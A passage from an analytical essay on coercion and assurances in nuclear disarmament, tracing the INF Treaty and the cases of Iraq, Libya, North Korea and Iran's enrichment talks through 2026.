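Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and met Reagan at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. They substantially narrowed their differences on nuclear arms, according to Reagan's directive after the meeting, *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian). But Gorbachev insisted on a single package that made any missile agreement depend on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defense program Reagan had announced in 1983. Reagan would not confine SDI research to the laboratory, and they left without a deal.

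Linking issues can make an agreement possible, as when the freeze on Pacific bases helped Japan accept a smaller fleet in 1922. But at Reykjavik, linking issues let the hardest dispute block agreement on an easier one.

In February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told the chief of the Soviet General Staff that the package made progress impossible. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) reports that on 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to "untie the package." Yakovlev thought the Soviet Union needed a major initiative to get any agreement in the two years before Reagan left office. This resembles another of Fearon's predictions, that states hold out less when they have less time to enjoy an agreement, although Yakovlev was worried about losing the chance to sign one.

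The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met the next day. Andrei Gromyko, who had answered Baruch in 1946, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package. He called this a step backward, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February, and the United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March.

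Once the Soviets began to concede, the United States asked for more. In April Secretary of State George Shultz pressed Gorbachev to include shorter-range missiles, among them the new Oka, which the Soviets said could fly only 400 kilometers. Gorbachev agreed, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 Okas, which angered many of its officers. Gorbachev also offered more thorough inspections than the Americans were ready for. In August West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed another obstacle by promising to scrap his country's Pershing missiles once the American and Soviet missiles were gone.

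By separating the INF negotiations from SDI, Gorbachev gave up a way to put pressure on SDI. He had hoped to follow the INF Treaty with a 50 percent cut in long-range weapons in 1988, while Reagan was still president, but the two sides did not sign a treaty reducing those weapons until 1991.

### What the two sides destroyed

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

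| Missiles destroyed | Intermediate-range | Shorter-range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States, which accused Russia of violating it, gave formal notice of withdrawal.

### Why Moscow accepted

*Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, attributes the treaty to NATO's unity, Gorbachev's rise and Moscow's wish to be rid of the Pershing IIs. Historians disagree about how much each factor mattered.

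The Pershing II deployment cannot explain the treaty by itself. Rowny argues that giving up the missiles in 1982 would have made a satisfactory treaty impossible, and deploying them did change the bargain, because the United States now had missiles of its own to destroy. But the Soviets first responded by walking out of the talks, and Moscow did not accept zero under Yuri Andropov or his successor, Konstantin Chernenko. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" by making the Soviet leadership dig in.

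Gorbachev's arrival explains the timing better. He wanted to end the arms race and accepted what Savranskaya and Blanton call a "hugely unequal" agreement as a step toward larger cuts. Soviet military studies had laid some of the groundwork in 1968 and 1972. They found that an army crossing a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometers a day, when its plans called for 150, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. This meant that missiles for fighting a nuclear war in Europe were less useful than official doctrine claimed.

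Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want those larger cuts. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that the country could not revive without shedding the burden of the arms race. But that burden was already heavy when Leonid Brezhnev and Andropov refused the same terms. Scrapping missiles the state had already paid for also would not have saved much.

The zero option also set the same limit, zero, for both sides, whereas Japan had signed a treaty that gave it a visibly smaller share. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that equal limits can still favor one side if they cover weapons that matter more to its rival. Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington. Gorbachev admitted this imbalance to the Politburo in July 1987 and defended it as necessary to clear nuclear weapons from Europe. The equal limit made the treaty easier to defend, but it can't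 explain why Moscow changed its answer, because Reagan had already offered it in 1981.

Another reason for the timing, according to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, is that political changes had made each government less sure that the other would cheat. The Americans wondered whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers studied how the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan. Vaynman argues that such uncertainty can make an agreement worth trying if it comes with close monitoring, and the INF Treaty had unusually intrusive inspections.

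The evidence best fits an explanation that combines Gorbachev and the Pershing II deployment. Without a leader who wanted deep cuts, Moscow would probably have kept refusing, as it had for more than a year after the missiles arrived. But even Gorbachev would have had less reason to give up every SS-20 if the Pershing IIs had not been deployed.

### Why refusal was not a catastrophe

NATO's plan came close to an ultimatum, since it set a deadline at the end of 1983 and a penalty for missing it. But the penalty was a missile deployment that NATO could reverse, and the offer stayed open after the deadline. Moscow could refuse, walk out, see the missiles arrive and still accept zero four years later. A state that refuses a demand backed by a threat of bombing may not get a second chance to accept.

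The Pershing IIs made refusal seem more dangerous to the Soviets, but the Soviet Union could still have answered an attack with its long-range nuclear missiles on land and in submarines.

Accepting was safe for the same reason. Brask's laboratories kept Arden cautious, so dismantling them invited a second demand. The Soviet Union did not depend on its SS-20s in this way, because it would still have had its long-range forces if Washington had broken its word. In return, the Americans had to remove the missiles Moscow feared most. Chernyaev wrote in the same diary entry that Gorbachev had recognized that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally."

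## Iraq, Libya and North Korea: what giving up weapons brought

Unlike Gorbachev, Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya had no nuclear weapons to protect them after they disarmed, and Kim Jong Un of North Korea would have had none if he had handed over his. The United States wanted all three to disarm while it kept the power to overthrow them afterward.

### Why a government might punish a state that gave in

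*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) gives several reasons why a government may punish a rival that has already met its demands, even though doing so uses up its own resources. It may have been insincere from the start, using talks to cover its preparations for war. It may attack because the concessions have left its rival weaker, or because it wants to make an example of the rival. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release.

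A sincere government can also fail to keep its promise. If it has several complaints and enforces them all with the same sanctions, settling one may bring the other side no relief. It may also lose control of its allies. In 1757 a British garrison surrendered Fort William Henry to a French general, who agreed to let it retreat. His Native American allies, who had come for plunder, rejected these terms and attacked the retreating column. A government can also change its mind because of what it learns. A state that admits to one hidden laboratory may convince its accusers that it has others.

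The assurance dilemma arises because stronger threats make several of these problems worse. Recruiting more countries to a sanctions campaign makes refusal more painful for the target, but each new member can keep its own sanctions in place after the target complies. Adding grievances to a sanctions bill wins votes in Congress but leaves the president less able to offer relief in return for a single concession.

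While Brask feared a second demand later, the target Pauly describes doubts that the present punishment will stop. Pauly argues that a state may accept a deal even if it doubts the long-term promise, but has little reason to accept if it expects no short-term relief.

He suggests three remedies. A government can attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that a partial concession brings partial relief. It can keep potential spoilers out of the talks. It can also show the target what it already knows, so that a confession reveals nothing new. These remedies are unlikely to occur to officials who think mainly about threats. The national security strategies that the United States published between 1987 and 2021 contained on average about thirteen times as many threats as assurances, by the count in *When Do Threats Work?*

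An invented example shows a benefit and a drawback of separating demands. Arden's sanctions cause Brask losses of 60. Arden wants Brask to scrap a missile, which would mean a loss of 20, and to hold free elections, which Brask's rulers count as a loss of 90 because they would be voted out. If Arden will lift the sanctions only when Brask does both, Brask does neither, since scrapping the missile alone would raise its losses from 60 to 80. If Arden offers to lift 40 of the sanctions for the missile and 20 for the elections, Brask scraps the missile and its losses fall to 40. But Arden then has only 20 of the sanctions left to press for elections.

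### South Africa: one set of sanctions for two demands

South Africa's white government faced demands to end apartheid and to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which would have opened its nuclear plants to inspection. In August 1977, after a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, the United States threatened serious consequences and offered to show South African officials its own photographs. President Carter cared more about stopping the test than about getting a confession, and wrote on a memo, "Let them save face." South Africa called off the test.

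South Africa built six bombs after its officials concluded that signing the NPT would not end sanctions that were also aimed at apartheid. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, described the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." President Reagan tried to separate the nuclear issue from apartheid, but in 1986 Congress overrode his veto of a bill that combined them. Congress had a good reason to keep them together, since sanctions relief for signing the NPT would have weakened the pressure to end apartheid.

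President F. W. de Klerk eventually gave way on both. The United States lifted the 1986 sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa ratified the NPT. Pauly thinks the government dismantled its bombs mainly because apartheid was ending and it did not want a Black-majority government to inherit them. He does not credit American assurances. The South African case therefore helps explain why a target refuses, but it is weak evidence about what would make one accept.

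### Testing power and restraint

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro used a survey experiment to test whether greater power makes promises less believable. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognize China's claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and threatens to harass nearby American forces if the United States refuses.

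The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the story's region, and whether China had kept a deal it made with Vietnam over other islands five years earlier or used it as a starting point for further demands. Respondents then rated how likely China was to act if the United States refused, how likely it was to act even if the United States complied, and how firmly the United States should resist.

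| Change in the story | Belief that China would carry out its threat | Belief that China would hold back after compliance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier deal | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

The first two columns of results use five-point scales, and the last uses a four-point scale. Greater power made the threat more believable and the promise less believable, as the assurance dilemma predicts. But the effect on the threat's believability was about twice as large, so on balance respondents became more willing to give in. Keeping the earlier deal made the promise more believable without weakening the threat. With other characteristics held at their averages, it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

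The typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat more credible. Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power could backfire when a threat is already fully credible, as American threats against small states often are. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also asked ordinary Americans about islands that another country administers. A ruler deciding whether to give up the weapons that protect him may care much more about a broken promise.

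### How often threats work

Threats against nuclear programs appear to succeed unusually often. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop such programs by threatening sanctions or force, of which 15, or 71 percent, succeeded. That is about twice the usual rate for threats over other issues. But he counts any nuclear concession as a success, even if it was temporary or involved only closing one plant or admitting inspectors. By his account, five of the 15 did not last, including North Korea's concessions of 1994 to 2003. Excluding those five and South Africa's disarmament, which he attributes mainly to other causes, leaves nine successes in 21 attempts, or 43 percent. Three of the nine are West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on American protection and had less reason to fear an American attack.

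Sechser counts a threat as successful if the target accepts the demand, whatever happens afterward. By his definition the American threat over Kuwait in 1991 failed, because Saddam refused to leave and the United States had to drive his army out. In Sechser's simple model the target can only accept or refuse, so a state that closed one plant when told to close them all would not have accepted, though Pauly would count that partial compliance as a success.

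Neither measure shows how well a particular threat would work if a government made it at random. Sechser's model predicts that threats will succeed more often against determined targets, because governments demand less of those targets. Pauly points out a similar bias in the record of broken promises. A state that expects betrayal doesn't disarm, so the betrayal it feared never enters the record.

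### Iraq: disarming without getting relief

UN Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire in April 1991. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors verify this. The Council would then lift the sanctions it had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq had a clear task and a stated reward, but the Council had to agree that the task was finished, and the United States could veto that decision.

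In 1991, Saddam's officials secretly destroyed most of the undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved it. They admitted only what they thought the inspectors already knew. In a meeting he recorded that August, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had handed over everything. "They didn't give you anything in exchange, not even a piece of bread," he said. He had not yet admitted everything. Because the destruction had been secret, he had little evidence when he later wanted to prove that the weapons were gone.

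In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen weapons programs, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq quickly released boxes of documents, which it claimed Kamil had hidden on his chicken farm. A CIA review written after the 2003 invasion, which Pauly quotes, judged this a genuine attempt to come clean. But at the time, the documents revealed work on biological weapons that the inspectors had not suspected, which led them to conclude that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

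American officials also weakened the promise in the resolution. France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions gradually as Iraq complied, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright went further, calling for a change of government in Baghdad and rejecting the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Rolf Ekéus, who led the UN inspectors, later said that his strategy could work only if the sanctions would really be lifted, and that no American leader could have risked lifting them.

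Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." In August 1998 he stopped cooperating with the inspectors. Congress made his overthrow official American policy two months later, and in December American and British aircraft bombed Iraq.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for the missing weapons after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had wanted above all to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his arsenal later. It also thought he had let others believe he might still have weapons, partly to deter Iran. Pauly finds no new support for the idea that he was bluffing Iran, and argues that fear of punishment explains the concealment better. But if Saddam did plan to rebuild, Washington faced a commitment problem too. Long-term monitoring, which Iraq had accepted in November 1993, could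 have reduced the risk that he would rearm.

The recordings also give some support to the view that Saddam defied the inspectors because American threats were too weak. In 1998 one of his vice presidents argued that the United States would not invade, citing its reputation after Somalia. Saddam agreed that a full war was unlikely, though he expected bombing. He may have defied the inspectors partly because he thought he could survive the consequences. In November 2002, when an American invasion looked much more likely, he let inspectors back in although nobody had given him a better assurance. Pauly admits that his theory fails this test.

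Missing assurances, unlike weak threats, explain why Iraq cooperated more when it hoped for relief and less after it was disappointed. By March 2003 there was no relief to hope for. President George W. Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country, after saying privately that the United States would invade even if they went. Leaving might have saved Saddam's life, but it would not have saved his government or prevented the invasion.

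### Libya: a promise that lasted eight years

In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Qaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programs. The invasion probably helped bring this about, and many people concluded that it had frightened him into agreeing. But according to *When Do Threats Work?*, he responded to the invasion, and later to Saddam's capture, by asking for more assurances. He suspected that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and then attack anyway.

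The two governments kept likely opponents of a deal out of the talks. They also privately showed Libya what they had learned by penetrating the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold the country nuclear equipment. Saddam had been afraid to reveal new information, but Qaddafi could now admit to the program without revealing much. Cebul and colleagues note that Qaddafi also sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his overthrow.

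Libya benefited from the bargain. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Qaddafi also gave up relatively little, because his engineers had struggled to make the nuclear program work.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, and his forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. In March the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed his army for seven months. Rebels captured and killed him in October.

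Pauly counts this as a broken assurance. The objection is that NATO intervened in a civil war unrelated to the weapons deal, and would have had the same reason to intervene without the deal. That is a good answer to the charge that the 2003 offer was a trick. Sanctions were lifted as promised, and Qaddafi stayed in power for more than seven years afterward, while foreign governments did business with him.

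This answer is much weaker for another ruler deciding whether to disarm, who wants to know whether he will survive, whatever reason a future government gives for attacking him. No American president can promise that the United States will never intervene in another country's civil war, and later presidents and prime ministers may not feel bound by such a promise anyway. The Libyan deal ended the punishment but left the longer-term problem of the ruler's survival unsolved.

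Keeping the nuclear program might not have saved Qaddafi. Libya was far from having a bomb in 2003 and might not have had one by 2011. A half-built program could have given NATO another reason to attack.

### North Korea and the Hanoi summit

Days after the bombing of Libya began in March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. In 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea. He meant the procedure of 2003 and 2004, when Libya shipped its nuclear equipment to the United States. North Korean officials took the remark as a reference to Qaddafi's death and threatened to call off Kim Jong Un's first summit with Trump.

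That summit went ahead in Singapore and produced only general promises. The two men met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019 to discuss specific terms. Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, North Korea's best-known nuclear complex, in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Trump told reporters that Kim had wanted all the sanctions lifted. Ri Yong Ho, the North Korean foreign minister, replied that his country had asked for the lifting of only the civilian parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017. Both accounts were partly true, because those five resolutions contained most of the economic pressure.

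Trump wanted North Korea to give up sites outside Yongbyon as well. Reuters reported the following month that he had handed Kim a paper calling on him to transfer his nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States. This was close to the most Trump could have demanded, although he also held out the prospect of a richer North Korea. The summit ended without an agreement.

| Proposal at Hanoi | What North Korea would give up | What the United States would give up | Position if the deal later failed |
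|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's | Yongbyon | Most of the UN's economic pressure | North Korea keeps its bombs and other sites, and China or Russia could veto new sanctions |
| Trump's | All its nuclear weapons and bomb fuel | Sanctions, on a schedule still to be agreed | North Korea has lost its main protection against an American attack |

Each side had good reason to reject the other's proposal. Trump would have given up most of his leverage for one nuclear complex, while Kim would have had to trust a country whose officials had just cited Libya as a model. A smaller exchange, such as part of Yongbyon for one of the five resolutions, would have put less at risk. If the Security Council had also agreed that the sanctions would return automatically after a violation, Washington would not have needed a new vote to restore them. Staged inspections might have reduced the risk in a similar way in 1946.

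Such an exchange would have worked only if Kim was willing to limit his arsenal. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, when Libya's bargain still looked like a success, so Qaddafi's fall cannot have been its original reason for wanting one. Its officials may cite Libya because it is a convenient excuse. Captured recordings show what Saddam said about sanctions in private, but nothing comparable has come out of Pyongyang. North Korea's public statements would probably be the same whether it feared Libya's fate or simply wanted to keep its bombs.

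A concrete offer would have been one way to test North Korea's complaints about broken promises. If it had turned down substantial relief that it could keep without giving up its existing bombs, those complaints would have looked less convincing. The Hanoi talks did not get that far. Qaddafi's death did not rule out a bargain elsewhere, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program four years later, in 2015.

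## Iran from 2013 to 2026: partial limits, zero enrichment and war

The limits Iran accepted in 2015 allowed it to keep enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and around 90 percent for a bomb. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a government that fears an Iranian bomb can demand that Iran give up enrichment entirely or let it keep some centrifuges and limit their use. The United States has tried both approaches since 2013.

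### The bargains of 2013 and 2015

In November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal in Geneva with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The same governments concluded a fuller agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015.

| Term | Interim deal, 2013 | Agreement of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment cap | 5 percent | 3.67 percent for 15 years |
| Stockpile | Iran dilutes or converts its 20 percent uranium (about 200 kg) and stops its low-enriched stock from growing | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, for 15 years |
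| Centrifuges | No new ones | 5,060 enriching, from about 19,000 installed, for 10 years |
| Duration | Six months, renewable | 10 to 25 years, depending on the limit |
| Sanctions relief | About $7 billion, with the main oil and banking sanctions still in force | An end to most nuclear-related UN, European and American sanctions, after inspectors confirm Iran's first steps |
| If Iran breaks the terms | The other governments cancel the relief | Any of them can bring back the UN sanctions in about 30 days |

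The interim deal gave Iran the kind of temporary relief that Japan had asked for in 1941. Iran's most worrying stockpile shrank and Iran received some money, so neither side lost much by continuing to talk. Each time they missed a deadline for a full agreement, they extended the deal.

The procedure for restoring sanctions solved the veto problem that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Under the 2015 agreement, a government that accused Iran of a serious breach could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a permanent member that made the accusation could restore sanctions alone. Iran had no comparable protection if the United States left. It could only stop observing the limits, which it reserved the right to do if sanctions returned.

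### How some enrichment opened a bargaining range

Once the United States accepted that Iran would enrich, the two sides could bargain over how much. Washington worried about breakout, a rapid or secret move beyond agreed limits to gain a decisive lead, which in this case meant making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Let B be the enrichment work still needed for that bomb and n the work that Iran's centrifuges can do in a year. Breakout then takes B/n years. If the other governments need a response window of R years, they can tolerate any plant for which

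n ≤ B/R.

If Iran refuses any plant smaller than m, a bargaining range exists when m ≤ B/R. A demand for zero enrichment sets n at 0, which is outside the range if Iran insists on any enrichment.

By a rough calculation, the 2015 limits on centrifuges and stockpiled uranium meant that Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. By the standard formula, a bomb's worth takes about 5,400 units, starting from natural uranium and leaving waste at 0.3 percent. The 5,060 old centrifuges that Iran kept could do about 4,500 units a year, and the permitted stockpile would have saved about a sixth of the work. The Obama administration also put this breakout time at about a year, and said that it had been only two or three months before the agreement.

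The stockpile limit mattered because partly enriched uranium shrinks B. When uranium reaches 3.67 percent, about 59 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade is already done. At 20 percent, 89 percent is done, and at 60 percent, 97 percent. The plant that needed a year to make a bomb's worth under the 2015 limits could do so in less than two weeks starting with 60 percent uranium. A large stockpile can therefore close the bargaining range even if Iran asks for no more centrifuges than before.

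### The twelve demands and what followed

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. On 21 May Secretary of State Mike Pompeo set out twelve demands. Iran was to stop enriching uranium, close its heavy water reactor, give inspectors access to every site in the country and account for its past weapons work. It was also to halt work on nuclear-capable missiles, release detained Americans, withdraw its forces from Syria and end its support for Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis and other armed groups. In return Pompeo offered to lift sanctions and restore full diplomatic relations, but only after lasting changes in Iran's behavior.

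This was a maximal demand with a conditional offer attached. It also tied one set of sanctions to many complaints, as Congress had done with South Africa, so Iran could have closed every centrifuge hall and still faced the sanctions because of its forces in Syria.

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year while European governments looked for ways to keep some trade going. In July 2019 it exceeded both the stockpile limit and the 3.67 percent enrichment cap. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. When the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it. American negotiators replied that they could not bind a future president.

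By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent and another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. These figures come from The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, which reports that inspectors can no longer locate the uranium. The total was almost 45 times the 2015 limit. About 42 kilograms at 60 percent is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had material for about ten.

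### The case for zero

Supporters of zero enrichment can draw the opposite conclusion from the arithmetic above. More than half the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done at 3.67 percent, and a partial limit leaves Iran with the centrifuges to do the rest and trained people who run them every day. A ban on all enrichment is also simpler to check, because any working centrifuge that inspectors find is a violation. The American consultants of 1946 had made the same argument about national atomic plants.

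The 2015 limits would also have expired. The cap on centrifuge numbers was due to begin lifting in January 2026, and the caps on enrichment and stockpiles in January 2031, whether or not Iran's government had become less hostile. Tying their relaxation to Iran's conduct would have partly answered this objection. In October 2026, Vice President JD Vance asked whether Iran could try to rebuild its enrichment capacity "five years from now," Outlook India reports. He also asked why a country that did not want a bomb needed 60 percent fuel. Israeli leaders have more reason to worry, because if they misjudge Iran's intentions, one or two bombs could destroy much of their small country.

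Iran's record of secrecy supports this case. Outsiders exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it. In September 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a second plant, which it had been building in secret at Fordow. American, British and French leaders revealed it to the public four days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025 and still has not let IAEA inspectors see it.

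The weakness of the case for zero enrichment is that Iran has to agree to it, or someone has to impose it and then verify it. Many countries with reactors buy their fuel abroad, so Iran could do without enrichment in practice. But its leaders have treated enrichment as a national right for two decades. Even when they suspended it between 2003 and 2005 during talks with European governments, they called the suspension voluntary and temporary.

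### The talks and strikes of 2025

In the spring of 2025 Trump gave Iran an ultimatum to make a deal within sixty days or be bombed. Talks opened in Oman on 12 April. Two days later his envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Iran did not need to enrich above 3.67 percent. The next day he said it had to stop enriching altogether, and by mid-May he was ruling out even 1 percent of an enrichment capability.

To get around the dispute, negotiators considered a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for several countries. An American proposal at the end of May reportedly let Iran keep enriching at a low level while the consortium was set up. Trump then said publicly that he would allow no enrichment, and Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei rejected the proposal. Meanwhile, Iran had been adding faster to its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which made a partial limit harder to defend in Washington.

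Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks. Trump said his sixty-day deadline had expired the day before the attack. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also left outsiders knowing much less about its uranium. Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the attack, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspectors would return. Later that month UN sanctions came back under the 2015 procedure, which Britain, France and Germany had triggered weeks before it expired. Iran ended the Cairo accord in November.

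### The war of 2026 and the June memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei in the opening strike. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, complained that this attack too came during diplomatic talks, according to the Indian news agency ANI (2026). Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but clashes continued, and the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April.

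By June the two governments were bargaining over partial terms again. Washington reportedly wanted Iran to stop enriching for up to 20 years, while the talks centered on a pause of about five, according to Times of Oman's *Iran-US deal* (2026). A pause has the advantage that negotiators can compromise on its length, which they cannot do with a permanent right to enrich. Iran offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium in return for sanctions relief, and Russia offered to take custody of it.

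In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding that allowed sixty days for talks on a final deal. *US releases official agreement with Iran* (Treene, Liptak and Salem) printed the memorandum's fourteen points. The United States would begin lifting the blockade at once, make Iran's frozen funds available and allow it to export oil. Iran would arrange safe passage through the strait, free of charge for sixty days. Talks on the nuclear program would start only after both sides had begun these steps, and until then Iran would keep the program as it was.

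The memorandum fixed one nuclear term in advance. The parties would at least dilute Iran's enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision, whatever else they decided to do with it. China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) summarizes the version that Iran's state news agency published, which contains the same term. Neither version gives a target enrichment level. Diluting all 440.9 kilograms to 3.67 percent with natural uranium would make about 8,800 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, more than forty times what Iran could hold under the 2015 agreement. Dilution would lengthen breakout time considerably, but Iran would still have to convert, sell or safely store most of the product.

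The order of the steps was sensible, since shipping and oil sales are easier to start and stop than a nuclear program. But the deal's wording was too imprecise to survive a dispute. Iran claimed the right to manage traffic through the strait, while American forces oversaw another route along the coast of Oman. About a week after the signing, Iran began firing on ships using the Omani route, according to ETV Bharat's *60-Day Deadline For An Iran Peace Deal Is Expiring* (2026). The United States struck Iran on 7 and 8 July, and then for 13 nights from 11 July, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026). The United States also canceled the permission to sell oil and reimposed the blockade.

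Each government said the other had broken the memorandum first. The memorandum provided for a body to monitor compliance but named no members, and it included no procedure for settling complaints before either side retaliated. The 2015 agreement had allowed about a month for settling them.

American officials added another problem by calling the memorandum a political document and saying that Iran had made further nuclear commitments through private channels. Kennedy had kept his own concession secret in 1962 and then carried it out, whereas Washington was now claiming a secret concession by its rival, which Iran could deny. Israel expected Iran's enriched material to be removed. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* quotes Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office as saying that Trump had promised this, while Iranian state media said that removal was not on the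 table.

The sixty days ended on 17 August. Trump declined to renew the memorandum and said that Iran would not make the kind of deal he considered necessary, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026). Baghaei said that negotiations had never begun.

### The deadlock of November

Iran's terms had become tougher by then. The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires* describes a proposal of 8 August in which Iran demanded war reparations and the withdrawal of American forces from around Iran before it would reopen the strait. In June it had agreed that the withdrawal could come after the final deal. A deputy foreign minister said that the blockade of the strait would last until Washington accepted defeat, which would have left Trump no way to settle without losing face.

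In September Iran offered a seven-day plan through Qatari mediators, who later suggested shortening it to two days. The United States would fulfill its commitments on the first day, and Iran would open the strait and begin talks on the second. Fakti.bg's *Iran keeps plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the table* lists Iran's public conditions, which include an end to the naval blockade, sanctions relief and access to frozen assets. At the end of October Vance sent Tehran a letter calling for new talks. Iran called its tone "a good sign," according to Xinhua's *Iran signals Hormuz reopening within 2 days if U.S. meets demands* (2026).

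The talks did not resume. Hindustan Times reports that by late November the United States was asking for a clear plan and written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment.

| Issue | American terms | Iranian terms | Proposals in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 60 percent | Iran eliminates it, with a written guarantee | It stays in Iran, though Iran may dilute it | Dilution under the IAEA, or transfer to an agreed third country |
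| Future enrichment | Zero, according to Trump; a "meaningful" cut in capacity, according to Vance | Iran keeps the right to enrich and will negotiate a formula | A pause of between 5 and 20 years |
| First step | No agreement to Iran's order of steps | Washington eases the blockade and sanctions first | Seven days for the exchange, or two |
| Assurance | A lasting commitment that outsiders can verify | Protection against another war | China as guarantor |

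A draft framework that ANI (2026) reported on 31 October revived the idea of transferring the uranium to a third country. Jagran (2026), a Hindi-language newspaper, describes a proposal of the same date in which China would guarantee the deal. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, had already said that not even "a particle" of the uranium would leave, but he had not ruled out dilution. The United States had accepted dilution in Iran as the minimum in June, so the two governments are closer on the stockpile than they appear from their public demands, but much further apart on future enrichment.

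Their reports of each other's position are sometimes unreliable. JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile* quotes Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi as saying in November that the two-day plan was no longer on the table. Tehran Times' *Iran’s enriched uranium to be used solely in line with national needs*, an account of the same interview, quotes him as saying that the June memorandum no longer operates but the plan still stands. He repeated on 29 November that the plan still stood, according to TASS's *Iran’s plan for reopening Strait of Hormuz still on table*.

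On 1 December a Qatari official said mediators were still in touch with all the parties, but The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes no new negotiations.

### Araghchi's question

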